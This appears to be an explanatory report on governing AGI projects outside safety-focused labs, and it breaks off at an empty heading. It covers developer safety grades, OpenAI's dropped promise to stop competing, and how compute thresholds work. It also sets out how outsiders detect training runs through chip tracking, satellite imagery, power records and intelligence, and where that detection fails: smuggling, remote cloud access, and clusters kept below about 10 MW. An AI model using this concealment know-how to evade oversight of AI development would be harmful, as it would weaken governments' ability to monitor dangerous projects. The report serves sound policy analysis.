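# Governing AGI projects outside safety-focused organisations: monitoring, voluntary agreements and intervention

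## The projects concerned and who can act on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers are trying to build it. Many researchers think such a system could cause a catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because its owner gains power over everyone else. Some developers take precautions for that reason, but only with their own systems. An outside project, meaning an AGI project that no safety-first organisation controls, can create the same danger for everybody, whether a company, a state or a private group runs it. Governing outside projects involves finding them, deciding which call for action, and getting the people in charge to change course or stop.

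Which projects count as AGI projects depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) uses a looser definition, AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, so it includes projects ranging from DeepMind to one person's side project.

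Nobody can measure AGI directly, so rules and agreements usually refer to things people can count or test. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros). A trained model consists mostly of its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Most leading US developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards.

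### Four kinds of outside project

The easiest projects to identify are large companies that refuse to limit themselves jointly with their competitors. They have customers, investors and a government with authority over them. Meta, which has refused to coordinate a slowdown with its rivals, is one example. Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok, looks like another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release. It is not always clear which companies belong in this group. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but neither committed to go first. They would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China,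 stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

Foreign and state-backed developers are outside the direct authority of the government that is concerned about them. For the US government, they include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, Chinese companies that face US allegations of supporting China's military; Alibaba and Z.ai deny it. For the Chinese government, they would presumably include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have both reversed earlier bans on military use. Fewer projects are known to be housed entirely inside a government. Fitzgerald and colleagues found two in 2020, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence. Both are Chinese and had collaborated with a military medical academy.

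Open-weight developers and private groups are difficult to govern because a developer loses control of a model once its weights are published. Mistral in France and DeepSeek have both released open-weight models. Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, 30 were small, seven had no institution behind them, and the smallest appeared to be hobbies that took up less than one person's working time. Groups of that size could not train a frontier model from scratch, but they can build on an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train, which also limits what enforcement can achieve.

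Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but added that such a programme might well be classified. Their best evidence on concealment comes from the private sector. Of the 70 projects they eventually identified as active in 2017, six became publicly visible only after that year, and this count excludes any project that never became public. A well-known company can also keep a model out of view for a while. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing ended only after a period of broad internal use.

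These descriptions overlap. DeepSeek is foreign to most of the governments concerned about it and also publishes its model weights, so a measure that addresses one obstacle may not address the other.

### Who can act

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, separates the levers that each actor holds from the pathways by which others can influence that actor. The distinction is useful because the people most worried about a project often have no lever over it. A rival developer has no power to inspect xAI, for example, but can ask the US government to do so.

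The home government has the most direct powers, and the US government used some of them in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could have its capabilities assessed (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The public release followed on 9 July. These cases show that a government can hold back a frontier model at short notice, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so if the developer intended to refuse.

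A home government is also made up of several actors. In October 2026 a new US body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risks and assigned the official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. In the same week eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes both events, as well as political pressure against regulation. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that aimed to discourage AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October its donations had dried up, and groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

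Investors' influence is less certain. According to The Fletcher School, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26%. Neither has a majority, and the restructuring was mainly meant to attract more investment, which gives shareholders little reason to ask for delay.

| Actor | What it can do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Agree on common limits, share safety methods, deny access to their models, slow their own work | Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditional support for a pause | Each waits for the others |
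| Suppliers and investors | Withhold chips, cloud computing or money, or attach conditions to them | Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI | They profit when the developer grows |
| Home government | Pass laws, inspect, sue, restrict or suspend a model | US suspension order for Fable 5 | Fear of handicapping its own industry; lobbying |
| Other governments | Set conditions for market access, control exports, impose sanctions, negotiate | EU obligations for general-purpose AI models | No authority over staff or data centres abroad |
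| International bodies | Set reporting standards, host agreements, check compliance if states allow it | The G7's Hiroshima reporting process | Dependence on what members volunteer |

Almost every row of this table applies to a large domestic company. A Chinese laboratory's own government and suppliers can act on it, and foreign governments can do so mainly through trade. None of the levers can be used against a secret programme until somebody finds it.

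### Early research on the problem

Before DeepMind or OpenAI existed, Shulman considered whether regulation could slow a race towards AI that designs its own successors, in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). Sceptics had argued that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman discusses how the nuclear comparison fails.

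Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. First, a few months' lead in self-improving AI could put a rival many technological generations behind, whereas a similar lead in nuclear weapons did not decide much. Second, developing AI could itself cause a disaster, even if nobody used it as a weapon, and every country would bear that risk while most of the gains went to the winner. These two differences give states more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear arms. The third makes a treaty harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspections would have to be extraordinarily intrusive. Punishing a violation afterwards, as states can with nuclear weapons, might also fail, because a state that cheated its way to an intelligence explosion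 might be strong enough to ignore the others.

Inspection is more practical now that training a frontier model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which is much easier to spot than a team of programmers. Punishing a project after it succeeds would still be too late, which is the main reason for wanting measures that work beforehand.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the race mathematically. It assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that each team has a reason to finish first, if necessary by skimping on safety, and works out the Nash equilibrium, at which no team gains by changing only its own level of caution. Extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More information also increases the danger, so publishing how close each project is could make the race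 riskier. The model is simple, and it gives grounds for care with disclosure more than for secrecy.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) divided the proposals of the time into societal measures, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and internal designs meant to make an AGI safe. Almost all measures aimed at projects outside safety-focused organisations are societal, because people outside a project can't choose how its system works.

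*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list all AGI projects. It found 45, in 30 countries, most of them not active on safety. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72, in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better search methods, which showed that there had been 70 active projects in 2017. About a quarter of projects were active on safety in both years (16 of 70 in 2017 and 18 of 72 in 2020). Of the other 2020 projects, 12 were moderately engaged with safety and four dismissed the concern. For the remaining 38 there was no information, though some of them may have done safety work in private.

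The surveys have a larger gap, because Fitzgerald and colleagues generally left out projects focused on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models. There were too many to assess individually, and experts disagreed about whether they counted as AGI research. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that the picture would change substantially if such techniques could lead to AGI. They also searched Alibaba carefully and found no AGI project, but in 2026 Alibaba Cloud is one of the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute grades. A register that depends on projects describing themselves as AGI projects will miss some of the ones that matter. It will also include some that use the term only as a label. The 2020 survey lists 39 of these separately, mostly small companies that advertised AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

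### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known attempt by a developer to prevent a race to AGI. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

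In the race model, this offer was sensible because it would take one team out of the race at the most dangerous moment and turn an opponent into a helper. But it was loose, since the Charter names nobody to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious or how close it is to AGI, which left OpenAI to judge its own competitors. The promise also never covered reckless rivals, so OpenAI remained free to race against an outside project, and arguably had a reason to.

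The promise is absent from the principles that OpenAI now says guide its work. *Our principles*, published by its chief executive in April 2026, lists five: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability (Altman, 2026). The closest passage to the old clause says that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. The passage does not specify what would trigger this collaboration or what OpenAI would have to do. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the commitment to step aside. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but the document does not explain why this commitment was left out. By June OpenAI (2026) was presenting the same five principles as the basis of its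 public policy work.

A coordinator should therefore not count on OpenAI standing aside. Other promises of this type may be just as unreliable, since this one was easy to make while AGI seemed far off and disappeared when its condition might plausibly have been met.

### The dispute over who is "safety-focused"

There is no agreement on which AGI projects are safety-focused, and so none on which fall outside that group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all present themselves as careful developers. They have published safety frameworks, test for dangerous capabilities and support external safety research. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

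Critics can cite the same companies' records in reply. Anthropic and OpenAI both had serious incidents with their own models in 2026. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if signs of danger appeared. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments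 have built a lasting replacement.

So a developer's description of itself is weak evidence. Outsiders can instead compare companies on a common scale, and the AI Safety Index is the most developed attempt to do this. The grades below are from its July 2026 edition.

| Company | Overall | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
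| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

(The Future of Life Institute once gives OpenAI a C+ in its text. A C+ needs 2.3 points, so the C in its tables is the consistent reading.)

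The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, then gave letter grades for the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and keeps individual grades confidential.

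On this evidence, there is a real gap between the top three companies and the bottom three. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document their testing and have frameworks that outsiders can criticise, while DeepSeek and Mistral have published no framework. But the grades measure companies against an absolute standard, and none comes near meeting it. The best grade in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human ability, is D+. It seems more useful to treat safety focus as a matter of degree than to conclude that none of the nine companies is safety-focused, as a strict reader could. This means asking which specific commitments each developer has made and who can check them.

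Small differences in the table deserve little weight. xAI scored 0.05 points below the 0.7 needed for a D-. The overall score is an average over six domains, so another 0.3 points in one domain, the difference between a D and a D+, would have lifted xAI out of the failing group.

Disclosure also strongly affects the result. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to take official company reports as truthful, and that it cannot assess, for example, how well a company guards its model weights. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of these is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered hold the top five places. This may be because careful companies are also open, but missing answers may explain some of xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh in the first edition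 for which it sent none. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that policy position and still run its laboratory carefully.

The grades are even harder to interpret for Chinese companies. The institute briefed its panel on Chinese regulation to reduce bias, and attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to that regulation rather than to the companies' own safety leadership. The grades' coverage is also limited, because the institute chose companies mainly from a public leaderboard as it stood on 11 April 2026, and a secret programme or a small private group cannot appear there. DeepSeek had dropped out of the leaderboard's top ten by that date, but the institute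 kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off.

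## Finding out who is building what

A large AGI project needs specialised chips, electricity, buildings and skilled staff, and outsiders can look for these even if the project publishes nothing about itself. How easy they are to spot depends mostly on the project's size.

### The hardware behind a training run

A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second loses some of that speed waiting for data and for other chips. If 40% of the speed goes into useful work, the chip completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 such chips would finish in 29 days, drawing roughly 140 megawatts (MW) if each chip and its share of the server use 1.4 kilowatts. With 1,000 chips, the run would take almost eight years.

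Newer chips reduce these numbers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's B200, a current chip, at about 2.5 times the speed of the older H100. *Methodology*, which documents the research group Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, gives the H100 just under 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the format Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. A B200 therefore does about 4.9 × 10^15. If the chip draws 1 kilowatt, Epoch AI's multiplier for the rest of the server and the network brings the total to 1.74 kilowatts.

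| | Chip doing 10^15 operations a second | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a 10^26 run | 2.9 million chip-days | 585,000 chip-days |
| Chips needed to finish in 29 days | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Power during those 29 days | 140 MW | 35 MW |
| Time on 1,000 chips | Almost 8 years | 1.6 years |
| Chips needed for a 10^24 run in 29 days | 1,000 | 200 |
| Power during those 29 days | 1.4 MW | 0.35 MW |

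Roughly half of this fivefold gain comes from the switch to 8-bit numbers. A developer who needs more precise arithmetic would use about twice as many chip-days on the B200.

A project is much easier to hide if it can accept a longer training run. Satellite searches start to fail below about 10 MW, which is enough to power about 5,700 B200s. Those chips would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a little over three months, or four to five months if the 10 MW also has to power the cooling. The slower chip would need more than a year on the same power. A 10^24 FLOP run needs far less than 10 MW, since it can be done with 200 B200s, which fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

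### Following the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a limit on AI computing into three problems: getting every new AI chip (often called a GPU) into a monitored site, finding the existing chips outside those sites, and stopping the monitored sites from breaking the rules. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements by problem, then asked how small a project could get before each measure failed. They think chip tracking and site monitoring keep working fairly well as projects shrink, but the search for hidden chips stops working.

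Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips will be impossible for the next few years. However, they assess only whether tracking is technically possible, leaving aside legal and commercial obstacles, and note that the details and costs still need work. For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on sales figures and customs records.

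Sales figures show how many chips exist and who the big buyers are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports. Companies report earnings quarterly, so the figures are a few months old, but buyers take about that long to install the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used data of this type to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

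However, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* says that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of chip use, but these cover only the leading developers, so they can't be used to find new ones.

Customs records also show where hardware is shipped, at least by country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Some customs records appear quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's monthly statistics put exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% on a year earlier. The figure alone does not show whether Malaysia was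 building a cloud industry or passing chips on to China. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because a new US export rule was about to take effect.

Comparing one country's import records with the other's export records gives stronger evidence, but it comes later. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The analysis came out in September 2026, when some of the servers could have been running for more than two years. Differences in how countries classify the same goods can also explain part of such a gap.

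Customs officers have nothing to record when developers use chips that stay abroad. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there. Most such access is over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

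A chip registry, a record of who holds each advanced chip and where, would close some of these gaps. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include one, and IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* recommended one when smuggling was still limited. If chipmakers had to register every chip before shipping it, a government would learn of a large purchase before the buyer could use the chips. The registry would miss chips already sold unless their owners declared them, and its accuracy would depend on how well the entries were checked.

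The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows how hard those checks can be. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found only about 86,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it gave no count. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the manufacturer has this much trouble counting one customer's chips, paper entries alone are not enough. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses methods that let regulators check a chip's location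 remotely, which could supplement those entries.

### How many chips are smuggled or missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

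Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

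The weakest input is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, with a wide range, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were a half, the export-side figure would fall by roughly half.

Other estimates look similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI took parts of its seller model from CNAS, so the agreement between the three estimates is less reassuring than if they were independent.

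More cases have surfaced since. C4ADS (2026) searched six months of government records, along with trade data, and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, though it is unclear how many of them Megaspeed itself bought.

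Chips with no known owner could be anywhere. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of them, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very high, since a million H100s in one place could finish a 10^26 run in about a day and a half. The count will also go out of date quickly, because the computing capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

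A count of chips can also overstate what a country can do today. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong until Beijing approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so in computing power this stockpile nearly matches Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Nobody can train models on the stored chips until they are installed, but approval could add them to China's usable computing power within months.

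### Looking for the buildings

A large project eventually has to put its chips in a building and cool them. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by three features that warehouses and factories rarely combine: cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images with 30-centimetre pixels are sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are much coarser but still show land clearing and new roofs, often a year or more before the site opens.

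*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A small research group can therefore afford to watch a known site, but searching a whole country is harder. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

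Images can mislead even at large sites. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooling unit for another. Nothing about smaller sites looks unusual. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size with training times, assuming 40% use and 8-bit arithmetic.

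| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider could notice | Time for 10^26 | Time for 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 15 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers on an oddly small building | 5 months | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 4 years | 15 days |
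| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 40 years | 5 months |

A project that nobody is hiding therefore goes undetected somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP is still slow at that size, but one of the eight proposals would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish in about two weeks. A developer could also spread a run across several small sites as methods for training over slow connections improve.

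The 10 MW threshold is approximate. It comes from one open-source classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Even if it misses smaller sites, satellite search is the most usable physical method today, because a government can do it without anyone's permission. Aircraft produce sharper pictures but need access to the airspace.

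Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check each one. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of commercial customers with similar loads. Investigators also need the utility to hand over its records, and a developer with its own generators leaves none. They can sometimes learn a data centre's planned capacity before construction starts from a permit application for backup generators, whereas the load appears only once the chips are running.

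Investigators can also easily check a suspicious purchase by comparing the power the hardware would need with the data centre capacity of the country receiving it. In a smuggling case that US prosecutors brought in 2026, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 MW of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred MW in total.

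### Horinger and Colossus 2

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are and how much power they draw. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of that argument. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye compared the site with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

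The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone has few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment. They used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat these buildings could shed, and from that estimated a capacity of 286 MW for servers and networking.

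Epoch AI's database entry *Huawei Horinger* uses several signs to judge which buildings were running. In some images, the cooling tower fans left coloured ghosts, which happens when a fan moves during the exposure. Another image seemed to show vapour above a tower. The entry also counts cars parked outside as a sign of operation. It treats three buildings as operational by August 2026, with 170 MW in use after an allowance for empty racks.

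The images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye relied on Huawei's estimated sales to infer what the three buildings held. Assuming four months between sale and installation, they arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three quarters of the performance of an H100. Together, the chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

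That range is wide, but it hardly affects the comparison. If the Colossus figure is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of Colossus's capacity. The range also matters little to whether Huawei could train a frontier-scale model there. At 40% utilisation, a 10^26 run would take about 18 days on the central estimate and 41 days at the bottom of the range, or twice as long in 16-bit arithmetic. Heim and Pilz's objection is stronger when applied to how the campus is used. It probably serves many customers, and the images do not show who is training a model there, or whether anybody is.

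Horinger was also easy to track. Land clearing began in October 2023, after an official ceremony and 20 months before the first building was running, and the local government announced the completion of another building. A developer trying to hide would leave outsiders much less evidence.

### Customers, staff and released models

A cloud provider that checks its customers' identities can know who is renting a large cluster before a training run begins. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a scheme the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power. These checks miss developers who own their data centres, and they work only if the provider can tell who is behind a customer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two Nvidia customers based in California had Chinese owners. Grunewald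 cites Chinese financing filings in which an online liquor retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and that company rented them to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The developer disputes the filings.

Hiring could be the earliest sign of an AGI project, because a project needs researchers before it needs a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, two of which would monitor where AI researchers work. They assess this monitoring only in combination with informants, permits and sales records, so it is hard to say how much it would reveal on its own. A small team that hires through personal contacts would probably go undetected.

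A sudden stop in publication can be as informative as a job advertisement. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This method works less well on AI companies, which keep much of their research private. When they do publish, their papers sometimes describe the hardware. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible, along with technical claims in a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder.

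Released models are the strongest evidence that a project exists, but they appear later than other evidence. They can also show how they were made. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Chinese models. A model's abilities are a less reliable guide to the size of the project, because a developer can get a strong result from a modest cluster by training on another model's outputs. Outsiders cannot examine a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

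### Intelligence and deliberate concealment

Governments would have to rely more on intelligence to find a project that is deliberately hidden. An informant can reveal a plan before anyone orders chips, and can explain what a building is for, which satellites can't do. Intercepting communications is less promising, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre and the owner can disconnect the training network from the internet. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions may help with underground sites, but they have to be nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding a new one.

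Outsiders cannot easily judge how much all this adds, because agencies do not publish what they can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The owner would have to disguise the cooling, generate power off the grid, obtain the chips without a traceable sale and keep the staff quiet, possibly for years. A project hidden from one detection method is often exposed to another. For example, a data centre inside an ordinary-looking warehouse can escape a satellite search but still appear in the local electricity company's records.

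## Setting the point at which a project calls for action

After finding a project, a government still has to decide whether to act, because many organisations train AI models and most of those models are harmless. Governments therefore need a trigger, meaning a quantity they can measure and a level above which duties or restrictions apply. Any level will cover some projects that pose no danger (false alarms) and overlook some that do (misses). The right level depends on what the developer must do once a project exceeds it, since a false alarm does little harm if the developer only has to file a report, but a great deal if it has to stop training.

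### Why governments started with compute

Training compute was the first trigger that governments adopted. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

Basing the threshold on training compute made sense at the time. A developer knows roughly how many operations a run will take before it begins, so a duty can apply before the model exists. An inspector can check the number against the chips, the running time and the electricity bill, and outsiders can estimate an upper limit from satellite images, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. Models trained with more compute also tended to be more capable, as long as the methods stayed the same. No publicly known model in 2023 had used 10^26 operations,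 so the order burdened almost nobody.

By late 2026 the figure looked too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong. So a rule based only on each model's compute would have missed most of a leading developer's output.

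A reply to that comment notes that it says only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If they did, a law that covers any developer that has trained a single model above 10^26 would still cover Anthropic, but not a rival that reached similar ability without a training run of that size.

Lowering the threshold draws the opposite complaint. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 because it is about 100 times below the leading models. He thinks it would burden small developers and help their richer competitors. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, since most of the 2026 Claude models exceed 10^25 by less than a factor of ten. The concern about small developers is more serious,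 and a compute figure alone can't settle it.

### How fast a compute threshold decays

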